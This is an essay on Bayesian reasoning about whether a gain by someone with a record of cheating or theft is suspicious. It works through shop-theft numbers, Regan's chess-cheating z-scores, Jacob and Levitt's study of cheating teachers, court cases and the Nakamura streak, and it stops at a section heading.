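In ACFE's survey, investigators marked which of 20 listed behaviors the fraudster had shown. They marked living beyond one's means for 39% of fraudsters, which is the basis for the 40% in the shop example. Living beyond one's means has been the most common answer in every edition since 2008.

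The survey included only cases where the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had done it, so it doesn't show what share of honest employees seem to live beyond their means. If that share is 2%, the likelihood ratio for the car is about 20 instead of 8, and if it is 10%, the ratio is about 4.

The 39% may be too high. The investigators answered after they had identified the culprit, and an expensive holiday is easier to remember as suspicious once you know the person who took it was stealing. They were also judging the culprit's income from outside, much as the colleague at the shop is.

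A related figure sounds more impressive than it is. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one of the 20 warning signs. But suppose each sign appears in 5% of honest employees, independently of the others. The share of honest employees with at least one sign is then

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and the likelihood ratio for having at least one sign is only 84/64, or about 1.3. In reality the signs probably overlap, so the honest share would be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The list also includes financial difficulties, which 29% of the fraudsters had. So an employee who spends freely can match one sign and an employee who is short of money can match another.

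### Expected results and ordinary rebounds

For results in a game, a rating can supply the baseline in advance. In the Elo system used in chess, a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

A player rated 1600 who meets opponents rated 1800 should score 0.24 per game, or 2.4 points in ten games. A score of 5 is about twice that. But ratings lag behind ability. If the player has studied for two years without entering a tournament and now has the strength of an 1800 player, we should expect a score of 5.

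This happened on a large scale during the pandemic, when official ratings stood still while young players kept improving. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tests chess games for signs of cheating, and a stale rating would make an improving teenager look like a cheat. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), he describes estimating how much these players had really improved as his main scientific role in that period.

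Luck can also distort a baseline. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one, because part of the extreme result was chance. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) gives the example of students with very high midterm scores, who on average do less well in the final exam without having become less able. For the same reason, a very bad result tends to be followed by a better one.

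A student with a record of cheating might since have averaged 70 on closely supervised tests, with a standard deviation of 8, so that about two thirds of the scores fall between 62 and 78. If the student gets 56 on one test and 78 on the next, 14 of the 22 points gained only bring the student back to the average, which is what one should expect if nothing has changed. The remaining 8 points are one standard deviation, and the student would do at least that well on about one test in six.

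People often start paying attention at a low point, which makes this mistake more likely. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients seek treatment when their symptoms are worst and many would then improve even if the treatment did nothing. Someone who has just lost a job or served a ban for cheating may be having an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year after that looks like a sudden success by comparison.

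A record of cheating can also hide a gain. Suppose the student averaged 85 while cheating and 70 since. A new run of 85s should be compared with the 70, because the earlier average came partly from cheating. Someone who included the earlier scores in the baseline might mistake the 15-point gain for a return to old form.

If the observer can wait, later results help to show whether the gain was luck. A lucky score tends to be followed by a lower one. If the scores stay high, the gain was probably not luck, but it could have come from either better study or continued cheating.

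### Regan's z-scores

A tournament gives only a handful of results per player but hundreds of moves, so Regan looks at the moves. Chess programs, known as engines, now play far better than any human, and a player who gets help from one will tend to choose the moves it ranks highest. Regan checks whether the player chooses those moves more often than expected for someone of that rating.

Regan's program starts from the rating and estimates the probability that such a player would choose each legal move in each position. He compares this to painting the moves on a thousand-sided die, with more sides for the likelier moves, and rolling it. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of times the player should match the engine. The *z-score* measures how far the actual number is from that, as Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) sets out:

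z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation.

If a player is expected to match the engine on 50 of 100 moves, with a standard deviation of 5, then 65 matches give a z-score of 3. Regan lowers the z-scores he calculates by 10–15% because neighboring moves often belong to the same plan and so are not independent.

An honest player scores 4 or more by chance in about 1 performance in 31,574. Treating that figure as odds of 31,573 to 1 that a player with such a score cheated is the prosecutor's fallacy, because it ignores how common cheating is. Regan therefore adjusts for the base rate of cheating, which he puts at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for games in person and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. Using the lower rate in each case, a score of 4 gives odds of about 300 to 1 that an online player cheated, which is close to decisive, but only about 3 to 1 for a player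 in person, which leaves a lot of doubt.

These odds assume that every cheater has a z-score of at least 4. If only one in ten does, the likelihood ratio drops from about 30,000 to about 3,000, and the in-person odds go from 3 to 1 in favor of cheating to about 3 to 1 against. Regan argues that the share of cheaters a test catches makes no difference, because a test that catches fewer cheaters will generally flag fewer honest players too. That doesn't seem right for a fixed z-score. If his model is accurate, honest players reach 4 once in 31,574 performances, regardless of how many cheaters do.

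### One hundred players and fifty events

Regan's other main correction is for the number of performances that someone could have tested. Suppose an official follows 100 players who have served penalties for cheating and are now completely honest. At 50 events each, that makes 5,000 performances.

| z-score | Chance in one honest performance | Expected number in 5,000 | Chance of at least one in 5,000 |
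|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 44 | 114 | almost 100% |
| 3 or more | 1 in 741 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 4 or more | 1 in 31,574 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 5 or more | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The official will almost certainly see several scores of 3 or more, and each would look damning to someone who knew only about that player and that event. Even a score of 4 would turn up in about one such group in seven.

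*Littlewood's Law* applies this to the whole chess world. A well-known weekly collection of tournament games contained about 1,000 performances per issue, so a score of 4 by an honest player should appear about every seven months and a score of 5 about every 60 years. Regan proposed 5 as the standard for acting on statistics alone. He would ignore a single score slightly above 3 unless something other than the player's moves or results had drawn attention to the player.

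The corrections for the base rate and for the number of looks overlap, so applying both in full would count the same doubt twice. If 1 performance in 5,000 involves cheating and every cheater scores at least 4, then 5,000 performances contain on average one cheater and 0.16 honest players with such a score, so the odds that a high scorer cheated are about 6 to 1. In 50,000 performances there would be ten cheaters and 1.6 honest players, which gives the same odds. Someone with a sound base rate can therefore leave out the size of the pool.

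The base rate has to be the rate for one event. A player with a 5% chance of cheating once in 50 events has a 0.1% chance of cheating in any particular one. Using the 5% with the score from the most striking event would overstate the starting odds about fiftyfold. This mistake is easy to make when a player has a record, because "he has cheated before" seems to apply equally to every event he enters.

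The number of looks also matters if the accuser has searched a player's history for the most remarkable stretch and we see only that stretch. Long winning streaks, such as the one that brought suspicion on the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, raise the same problem. It also arises in the shop. If 5% of honest workers show something in a given year that their wage does not explain, and the years are independent, about 23% will do so at least once in five years, so a colleague who has been watching for that long should not be very surprised by one car.

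A high score is less likely to be a coincidence when there is separate evidence related to cheating. Regan gives the example of officials finding a phone on a player during a game. So few players carry one that an honest player would very rarely have both a phone and a high score, so even a score of 2.5 would be serious. Green sneakers might be rarer than phones, but they have nothing to do with cheating, and pointing to them afterwards would just be another way of singling someone out.

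### How much a few engine moves are worth

The likelihood ratio also depends on the chance of seeing such a gain if the person did cheat, and there is now some evidence about this for chess. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) had equally strong chess engines play each other, with a much stronger engine helping White on a limited number of moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 per game.

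| Moves with help | Well-chosen moments | Random moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from the timing of the help. In the simplest version of the well-chosen help, the strong engine supplied a move only when it was clearly better than the one the weaker engine was likely to play. Five moves of help at random moments raised the score only to 0.585, so a player who occasionally checks a phone without knowing when it matters would gain very little.

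By the Elo formula, a score of 0.67 against equal opponents, from one well-timed move per game, corresponds to a gain of about 120 rating points, and a score of 0.91, from four such moves, to about 400. These are probably upper limits for people, who waste good positions more often than engines do. Keren suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the scores, which would reduce the gains to roughly 65 and 275 points.

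Regan's critics object that his method could miss players who cheat on only a few critical moves, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose a player makes 30 moves per game over nine games and normally matches the engine on half of them. The expected number of matches is 135, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the player uses the engine to find one move per game that they would not have found alone, they gain 9 matches and have a z-score of about 1.1, which nobody would notice. With four such moves per game, the z-score is about 4.4 before Regan's reduction.

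A low z-score is therefore weak evidence that a player was honest. The player's results might not reveal cheating either. Cheating on one well-timed move per game would add about a point over nine games, and many honest players have a tournament that good.

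## Weighing the innocent explanations

The worker's car may have an innocent explanation that the colleague doesn't know. The worker's sister, for example, might know that their aunt died in March and left them money. Whether a gain looks unexplained depends largely on how much the observer knows about the person's life.

The same car can therefore justify different degrees of suspicion in different people. In the shop example, 5% of honest workers with a record show a gain that puzzles a colleague. Suppose a worker's sister would know the source of four in five of those gains, but would be as puzzled as the colleague by a gain from theft. Only 1% of honest workers would then have a gain that puzzles their sister. For her, the likelihood ratio is 40 instead of 8, and the probability of theft is 68% instead of 30%.

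### Where the 5% comes from

To estimate how often honest people show such a gain, one can list the innocent explanations and add up their contributions. With E₁, E₂ and so on for the explanations,

P(G given not W) = P(E₁ given not W) × P(G given E₁ and not W) + P(E₂ given not W) × P(G given E₂ and not W) + … + a remainder for unlisted causes.

Each term in the formula is how common an explanation is among honest people, multiplied by how often it produces a gain like this one. The formula counts a gain twice if two causes would each have produced it, but such overlap is rare enough to ignore here. The table applies the formula to the 9,500 honest workers with a record. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen so that the terms add up to the 5% used so far.

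| Innocent explanation | Honest workers who have it in a year | Chance that it produces a visible gain | Share of honest workers with such a gain | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 152 |
| Gift or inheritance | 4% | 25% | 1.0% | 95 |
| Partner's income | 5% | 16% | 0.8% | 76 |
| Second job | 6% | 10% | 0.6% | 57 |
| Winnings | 0.4% | 50% | 0.2% | 19 |
| Anything else | | | 0.8% | 76 |
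| Total | | | 5.0% | 475 |

The weight of an innocent explanation depends on both how common it is and how likely it is to produce a visible gain. Winnings are the most likely to produce one, but so few people win a large sum that winnings account for only 19 of the 475. Second jobs are fifteen times as common, but most of them pay for rent and groceries, which no colleague would notice.

The numbers also depend on what the gain is. Loans come first in this table because people often borrow to buy cars. If the colleague had seen $12,000 in cash in the worker's locker, the number for loans would fall almost to zero, because people rarely keep borrowed money that way.

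The number to compare with the 200 thieves is the total of all the innocent rows, 475. An accuser can make each row look weak on its own by correctly pointing out, for example, that hardly anyone wins the lottery or that most people inherit nothing in a given year.

### When someone confirms an inheritance

Suppose the colleague now learns that the worker did inherit money this year. Theft becomes less probable, because the inheritance is enough to explain the car. When confirming one cause that accounts for the evidence makes another cause less probable, the effect is called *explaining away*.

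Of the 10,000 workers with a record, 400 receive a gift or inheritance in a year. If workers who are stealing receive them as often as the rest, 380 of the 400 are honest and 20 are stealing. A quarter of the honest ones, or 95, show a visible gain. Those who are stealing could show a gain from the theft or from the gift or inheritance. The chance that neither produces one is 60% × 75%, or 45%, so 55% of them, or 11, show a gain. Of the 106 workers with both a gift or inheritance and a visible gain, 11 are stealing, or about 10%.

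The car raised the probability of theft from 5% to 30%, and the inheritance lowers it to 10%. It stays above zero because someone can inherit money and steal in the same year. If a bank statement shows that the worker bought the car with the inheritance, the car is no longer evidence of theft, and the probability returns to 5%, where it was before anyone noticed the car.

The mere possibility of an inheritance doesn't change the probability of theft, because the table already includes the 95 workers with a gift or inheritance. A friend who says "maybe an aunt died" therefore adds no information. If the worker says so, that is new evidence, but its weight depends on how readily a thief would say the same.

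Explaining away also fails if the confirmed cause is too small. A $2,000 inheritance leaves $10,000 of the car's price unexplained. It can also fail if thieves are more likely than honest workers to have the confirmed cause. Suppose the worker turns out to have won money gambling, and thieves are five times as likely to have such a win because more of them gamble heavily. Of the 500 thieves, 10 have a win, and 7 of those show a gain. Among honest workers, 19 have a win and show a gain. The probability of theft is then 7/26, or 27%, so the win has hardly reduced the suspicion.

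Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that confirming one cause can even make another more probable, depending on how the causes interact. Suppose the shop loses stock rather than cash, and the colleague discovers that the worker runs a weekend market stall. The stall could provide honest income, but it is also a place to sell stolen goods. Suppose thieves without a stall show a gain 5% of the time, because they have nowhere to sell what they take, and thieves with one show a gain 80% of the time. For honest workers, the figures are 5% and 10%. The gain then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a worker without a stall and 8 for a worker with one, so finding the stall makes theft more probable.

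### The likeliest story on the list

Without any confirmation, theft is the most likely single explanation for the car. It accounts for 200 of the 675 unexplained gains, compared with 152 for loans and 95 for gifts and inheritances. Someone who chose the most likely explanation for each worker would accuse all of them of theft and be wrong about 70% of them.

The ranking also depends on how finely one divides the list. If half of the thieves take cash and half take stock, listing these as two explanations with 100 workers each would put loans first, even though nothing about the worker has changed.

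Judges can make the same mistake. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) discusses two English family cases, including *Re D*, which Mostyn had decided himself. He had to determine whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. The parties agreed that there were three possibilities: a nurse wrongly thought the oxygen was off, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off deliberately.

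The local authority's lawyer asked Mostyn to decide first whether the oxygen had been off at all. He thought it probably had, and gave 55% as an illustration. English courts treat a fact as certain once they find it more likely than not, so he would then have had to ignore the 45% chance that the nurse was mistaken and choose between the student nurse and the mother. If the student nurse was the more likely of the two by 60 to 40, the real probabilities were 45% for a mistake, 33% for the student nurse and 22% for the mother. Under the two-stage method, he would have blamed the student nurse on a probability of 33%. If the 60 and 40 were reversed, he would have blamed the mother on the same probability.

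The other case, *Re L*, concerned a ten-year-old girl who died by strangulation. The judge put the probability of suicide at about 10%, of an accident at about 45%, and of an act by a family member at about 45%. He added the probabilities of suicide and accident, which came to about 55%, and held that the local authority had not proved its case.

The Court of Appeal rejected this approach as "pseudo-mathematical". It relied on an earlier judgment that one cannot properly speak of a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it hasn't. Hunt and Mostyn reply that after a coin has been tossed and covered, the probability of heads is still a half for anyone who hasn't looked. Mostyn was defending his own judgment, but the reply is right. The Court of Appeal also said that judges should ask whether the case for believing that an event happened is more compelling than the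 case for not believing it. If the second case includes every alternative, this is much the same as adding up their probabilities.

The legal scholar Pardo, whom Hunt and Mostyn quote, raises a more serious objection. Suppose a plaintiff's story is 40% likely and the defendant's is 20% likely. Pardo thinks the plaintiff should win, because it would be unfair to count all of the unknown 40% in the defendant's favor. That may be a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but the plaintiff's story is still only 40% likely, and someone who wants to know whether a worker stole needs that probability. The House of Lords also required more than the best available story in *The Popi M* (1985). The owners of a wrecked ship blamed a collision with an unidentified submarine. That seems to have been the best explanation anyone gave, but the court thought it improbable and held that the owners had not proved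 their case.

### Causes nobody has thought of

In the two family cases, the parties had agreed on a complete list of possibilities. Nobody can list every explanation for the car, so the table has a row for anything else. That row matters little at first, since it covers only 76 of the 675 gains. But suppose an investigator finds no loan, no gift or inheritance, no partner with money, no second job and no winnings. Only the 200 thieves and those 76 remain, so the probability of theft is 72%. As someone rules out more of the ordinary explanations, the answer depends more on the size of the remainder, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. If the true remainder were 0.4% instead of 0.8%, the probability would be 84%, and if it were 1.6%, it would be 57%.

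Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that in criminal trials there is generally no sensible way to choose this number. He borrows an example from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén in which you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A break-in would make all of this likely, but we can't say how likely it would be if "something else happened" without knowing what the something else was. If we set the probability of unknown explanations too low, we leave no room for good ones that turn up later, and if we set it too high, we can never prove anything.

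Jellema's solution is to ask instead whether there is good evidence that a plausible explanation is missing from the list. If there is, the court should not treat guilt as proved. If there isn't, it may treat the list as complete, even though it can never be certain. A defense lawyer who says only that something else might have happened has therefore not given a reason for doubt.

He suggests four things to look at, and they are easy to apply to the car:

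- **How good the search was.** A colleague who has thought about the car for a minute has hardly searched. Jellema also gives the example of police who investigated only one suspect, which is an obvious danger if someone's record is the reason for the investigation.
- **How well the known explanations fit.** If the till always balances and the credit file shows no loan, both theft and a loan fit badly, and something is probably missing.
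- **How good the evidence is.** Bank statements can point to explanations that nobody had considered, but a glimpse of a car can't.
- **How difficult the case is.** One payment into one account is easier to understand than the finances of three relatives who lend each other money.

A thorough search is not always necessary or sufficient to justify believing that there is no other explanation. The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya proposed that a list of explanations is good enough if the investigators drew it up responsibly. Jellema replies with the example of a lazy detective who arrives at a jewelry store after the staff have caught the robber. The robber confesses, and the staff have him on camera. The detective does almost nothing more, but is justified in thinking that there is no other explanation. A hard-working detective with a complicated murder and conflicting witnesses may find no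 alternative to the main suspect and still have good reason to think that she has missed one.

Jellema is probably right that the number can't be estimated for a single unusual crime. Unexplained gains are more common, so an auditor could sometimes estimate it by looking back at, say, 50 gains that first seemed suspicious but turned out to be innocent, and counting how many had a cause that was not on the list. If eight did, the remainder would be 16% of honest gains, which corresponds to the 0.8% in the table. This estimate would be too low if the strangest causes are also the least likely to be discovered.

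When someone thinks of a new explanation, its probability should normally come out of the remainder. For example, an insurer may have paid for the car after another driver wrecked the worker's old one. Workers who received such payouts were already counted among the 76 in the last row, so naming this explanation does not raise the total above 5%. The total should rise only if such payouts turn out to be more common than the whole row allowed for.

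### Finding something to check

A useful check looks for evidence that would differ depending on how the worker paid for the car. A loan should leave monthly repayments, an inheritance should leave a will or a bank transfer, and a second job should leave hours when the worker is regularly somewhere else. Theft from the till should leave shortages that follow the worker's shifts and stop during the worker's holidays. Looking harder at the car will not separate these explanations, because they all account for it. Finding out that the worker has also bought a new phone helps little more, because either stolen or inherited money could pay for one.

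Suppose the owner counts the till after each of the worker's shifts for a month, without announcing it or accusing the worker. The counts have a 70% chance of showing a clear shortage if the worker is stealing and a 10% chance if not, because honest cashiers make mistakes. A shortage has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the probability of theft from 30% to 75%. If there is no shortage, the ratio is 30% divided by 90%, or one third, and the probability falls to 12.5%.

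The check has to cover the right period. A worker who stole all the money last spring and then stopped would pass this one.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Unlike a gain in money, a gain in test scores can be checked by repeating the test under supervision. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt studied cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, who could raise a class's scores by altering its answer sheets. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000, from more than 40,000 classes.

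A large gain in test scores could come from cheating or from good teaching, so Jacob and Levitt looked for things that only cheating would make likely. If a teacher has changed the answers, the pupils haven't learned anything extra, and their gains should disappear the next year. Changed answers should also leave odd patterns. Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable blocks of identical answers, answers that were too similar across the class, similarity concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

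In ordinary classes, odd answers and short-lived gains were only weakly related. Among the classes with the oddest answers, short-lived gains suddenly became much more common. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cutoffs.

They also tested the method on real answer sheets that they had altered. When they imitated a good teacher who had helped half the class get six more questions right, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time. When they imitated a crude cheat who had produced the same gain, it flagged the class more than 50% of the time. A flag was therefore at least 25 times as likely after cheating as after good teaching. If one in ten gains of that size came from cheating, a flag would raise the probability of cheating from 10% to about 74%. But the method caught only 4% of cases when the simulated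 cheat changed three answers for a quarter of the class, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence against small-scale cheating.

Earlier cheating helped predict later cheating here too. A classroom that the method had flagged in one subject was nearly nine times as likely to be flagged in that subject again the next year, according to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, a shorter account by the same economists. They could track only classrooms, not individual teachers, so staff changes may have hidden some of the repetition.

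In spring 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their predictions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that 117 classes took a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. Specially trained central office staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt had to choose the classes based on their gains so far and their answer patterns. The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, first on the original test and then on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

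| Group | Classes | Reading, original | Reading, retest | Math, original | Math, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 51 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 21 | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | 19.4 | | |
| Large gains and normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
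| All classes in the city | | 14.3 | | 16.9 | |

On the reading retest, the classes with large gains and odd answers lost all of their extra gain, while those with large gains and normal answers kept all of theirs. Pupils knew that the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, but the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points.

Regression to the mean is a more plausible explanation for the reading results than for the math results. In reading, the suspected classes had started with much larger gains than the classes with normal answers, so one would expect them to fall further even if nobody had cheated. In math, the two groups had started with similar gains, 30.0 and 28.8 points, but the suspected classes still lost 10.7 points while the others lost 3.3.

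*Rotten Apples* says the suspected classes' excess gains completely disappeared, which is true for reading but not quite for math. In math, the classes kept a gain of 19.3, above the city's original average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this is because they had selected classes partly for large gains, so the classes they wrongly suspected would tend to have made real improvements. Some classes also retook all three parts of the math test when only one part had looked suspicious.

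The classes with odd answers but ordinary gains suggest that looking only at sudden success can miss cheating. On the retest, these classes had made only about half of a normal year's progress, so cheating had apparently made poor teaching look average.

In reading, none of the 17 classes with large gains and normal answers lost more than 7 points, while over 80% of the suspected classes with large gains did. With so few classes, the true chance of such a loss after honest teaching could still be as high as about 16%, but even then it would be about five times as likely in a suspected class. The school system investigated 29 classes, where the average loss was more than a full year's progress.

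## Putting the record and the gain together

The 30% for the shop worker comes from three inputs: a starting probability of 5%, a 40% chance that a thief has a visible gain, and a 5% chance that an honest worker does. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Changed from | Changed to | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30% |
| Starting probability | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Starting probability | 5% | 10% | 47% |
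| Thieves who show a gain | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Thieves who show a gain | 40% | 80% | 46% |
| Honest workers who show a gain | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| Honest workers who show a gain | 5% | 1% | 68% |

Doubling the thieves' rate has exactly the same effect as halving the honest workers' rate, and doubling the starting probability has almost the same effect. Among the inputs whose range the observer can narrow, the one that deserves the most effort is therefore the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values.

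Even a thieves' rate of 100%, the maximum, would raise the updated probability only to 51%. The starting probability matters more. The range of 1.3% to 4% estimated earlier for this worker gives an updated probability of about 10% to 25%. To narrow the starting range, a colleague would need better crime statistics, which nobody in a shop can produce.

The honest workers' rate could easily be 1% or 10%, depending on how much the observer knows about the worker's life, and the observer can learn more. An hour spent looking into the worker's savings, loans and family is therefore more useful than an hour researching reoffending rates.

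Errors in the three inputs multiply. The probability of theft is 90% with the more suspicious value from the table for each input, and 4% with the more charitable values. Someone who already has a conclusion in mind can reach it by choosing inputs that each look defensible.

### When money is missing

Suppose $12,000 has disappeared from the shop's safe and exactly one of its ten employees took it. Nine have no record. The tenth is the worker with the conviction, whose record makes them ten times as likely to be the thief as each of the others.

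Giving each of the nine a weight of 1 and the worker a weight of 10 makes 19 in total, so the worker's starting probability is 10/19, or 53%. Then someone sees the car, which is still eight times as likely if the worker is the thief. The worker's weight rises to 80, and the probability of guilt is

80 / (80 + 9) = 80/89 ≈ 90%.

The same record and the same car gave a 30% probability of guilt when no money was missing. The main alternative then was that the worker had paid for the car honestly and there had been no theft. Now there has been a theft, and the only alternative is that one of nine people with clean records did it.

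The record strongly affects this calculation. If the car belonged to one of the other nine workers, that person would have a weight of 8, the worker with the record would still have 10, and the remaining eight would have 1 each. The car's owner would then have an 8/26, or 31%, probability of being the thief, while the worker with the record, who has shown no gain at all, would still be the likelier thief at 38%. This is a reason for caution about the factor of ten, which is an assumption. The multipliers discussed earlier for a theft or fraud record ranged from 4 to 22, and using 4 or 22 in place of 10 changes the 90% to 78% or 95%.

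The calculation also assumes that a theft took place and that an insider committed it. If there is a 50% chance that the shortage is a bookkeeping error or the work of a burglar, the probability that the worker took the money falls to 74%.

Finally, it assumes that nobody checked the other nine. The worker is the only one seen with a gain, but may not be the only one who has one. Even if all nine are honest, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them has an unexplained gain. If the owner checks all nine equally carefully and finds nothing, the probability for the worker rises to 93%, because a thief among them would have had a 40% chance of showing a gain. If one of them also has an unexplained gain, the probability for the worker falls to 86%.

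These changes are small because the record already makes the worker a much stronger suspect than the others. If nobody had a record, the person with the car would have a 47% probability of guilt, and anyone else with the same kind of car would be an equally strong suspect.

### Good's argument about batterers

The worker's defender might object that only about 5% of people with such a record steal in any given year. That objection is reasonable if the car is the only evidence, but weak if the safe is also empty.

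A famous version of this argument came up around the trial of O. J. Simpson, the former American football player accused of murdering his ex-wife. The prosecution spent the first ten days on evidence that he had been violent towards her. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor who advised the defense, considered this evidence irrelevant. He later wrote that fewer than 1 in 2,500 men who slap or beat their partners murder them.

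The statistician I. J. Good replied in two letters to *Nature*, in 1995 and 1996. Dershowitz's figure is the probability that a batterer will murder his partner. But the jury already knew that someone had murdered the woman, so it needed the probability that a batterer is the murderer, given that someone has murdered his partner.

Strogatz (2010), in *Chances Are*, explains Good's point by counting. Among 100,000 battered women, batterers would murder 40 in a year, at a rate of 1 in 2,500. The murder rate for all American women was about 1 in 20,000 a year, so other people would murder about 5 more. Batterers would therefore have killed 40 of the 45 murdered women, or about 89%. Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, cite the same figure, 8/9, from Good's second letter.

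If *a* is the yearly rate at which batterers murder their partners and *b* is the rate at which other people murder the same women, the probability is

a / (a + b).

Dershowitz was right that *a* is tiny, but *b* is much smaller still, and only the ratio between them matters after a murder.

Strogatz also corrects the estimate, because the rate of 1 in 20,000 includes women whose partners killed them. In 1992, people other than husbands and boyfriends murdered 3,504 of about 125 million American women, or 2.8 per 100,000. With that figure, the batterer is the murderer in 40 of 42.8 cases, or 93%.

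Both estimates assume that other people are no more dangerous to a battered woman than to any other woman. If they were three times as dangerous to her, perhaps because she lived in a more violent neighborhood, the 93% would drop to 83%. Dershowitz also seems to have assumed that nearly all women murdered by their partners had been battered by them. If only half had been, the 93% would drop to 88%, so the conclusion holds under either change.

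By comparison, husbands and boyfriends committed about 29% of all murders of women in 1992, so a history of battering is strong evidence against the partner of a murdered woman. As Strogatz points out, Simpson wasn't necessarily 90% likely to be guilty, because that probability also depends on the rest of the evidence.

The argument also applies to the empty safe, where *a* is the chance that the worker with the record would steal the money and *b* is the chance that one of the others would. It doesn't apply to the car, because a murder certainly has a culprit but an unexplained gain may not. In Good's argument, the alternative to the batterer is another murderer, which is rare. For the car, the alternative to theft is something like a loan or a legacy, which is common. In the shop example, honest gains outnumber gains from stealing by 475 to 200, so the equivalent of *b* is more than twice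 the equivalent of *a*.

So when nobody knows whether there was a theft, an accuser can't use Good's argument to dismiss the low rate at which people with a record steal again.

### Nakamura's 46 games

Remarkable results in chess also come without a known offence. In November 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew attention to a run of 46 online games in which Hikaru Nakamura had scored 45.5 points. These were blitz games, in which each player had three minutes for all of their moves. Kramnik calculated that this was the performance of a player rated 3627, while Nakamura's rating was about 3300, and he insinuated that Nakamura might have cheated. (FIDE, the international chess federation, has since banned Kramnik for two years, one of them suspended, over public accusations against players including David Navara.)

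Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, worked out the probability that Nakamura was innocent. His opponents had an average rating of about 2933, which gives him an expected score of 0.8916 per game. They treated this as his chance of winning each game, so the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is

46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286.

They assumed that a cheat would certainly produce such a streak, which makes the likelihood ratio 1/0.0286, or about 35. They used starting odds of 1 in 10,000, an estimate by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand. Multiplying by 35 gives odds of cheating of 1 to 286, so Nakamura was 99.6% likely to be innocent. With starting odds of 1 in 500, that probability falls to 93.5%.

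Maharaj and colleagues are right that Kramnik's argument is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, and their calculation is much better. But the 99.6% comes mostly from Anand's estimate, which may not measure the right thing. According to Chicago Booth's *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?*, Anand was estimating the share of online *games* in which someone cheats. If each game independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving cheating, about 1 in 218 runs of 46 games would contain at least one such game. But cheating is probably concentrated among a few players who do it often, so if Anand's guess was good, the right rate for a whole run lies between 1 in 218 and 1 in 10,000.

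Regan's estimate for online chess, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, is far higher. But it covers online players in general, and Maharaj and colleagues expect cheating to be rarer at the top because a famous grandmaster has more to lose than most players. Still, these experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while the streak multiplies the odds by only 35.

The 0.0286 is also less certain than it looks. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so the chance of an outright win may be lower than 0.89. But Maharaj and colleagues note that a blitz player can also win because the opponent runs out of time, and that an opponent frustrated by a loss is more likely to lose again. If Nakamura's real chance of winning each game were 92%, the chance of 45 wins would triple to 8.6%.

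#### Would a cheat have produced the streak?

The assumption that a cheat would certainly score 45.5 out of 46 is hard to believe, and it overstates the case against Nakamura. A cheat might use an engine in only a few games, lose on time while consulting it, or occasionally lose on purpose to avoid attention. If a cheat would produce such a streak only a fifth of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 35 to 7, and the probability that Nakamura is innocent rises from 99.6% to 99.9%.

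It matters much more for someone with a record. Suppose a player has cheated before and the starting odds that they cheated during these 46 games are 1 to 19, the same as the shop worker's. These odds are an assumption, since nobody has published a rate for such players.

| Starting odds of cheating | Probability of cheating if a cheat always produces the streak | If a cheat produces it a fifth of the time |
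|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Anand) | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 500 | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 50 (Regan's higher online rate) | 42% | 12% |
| 1 to 19 (player with a record) | 65% | 27% |

Whether cheating is more likely than not depends on the assumption for the player with a record, but the assumption makes no practical difference for Nakamura if we use Anand's figure.

#### Does it matter who picked the games?

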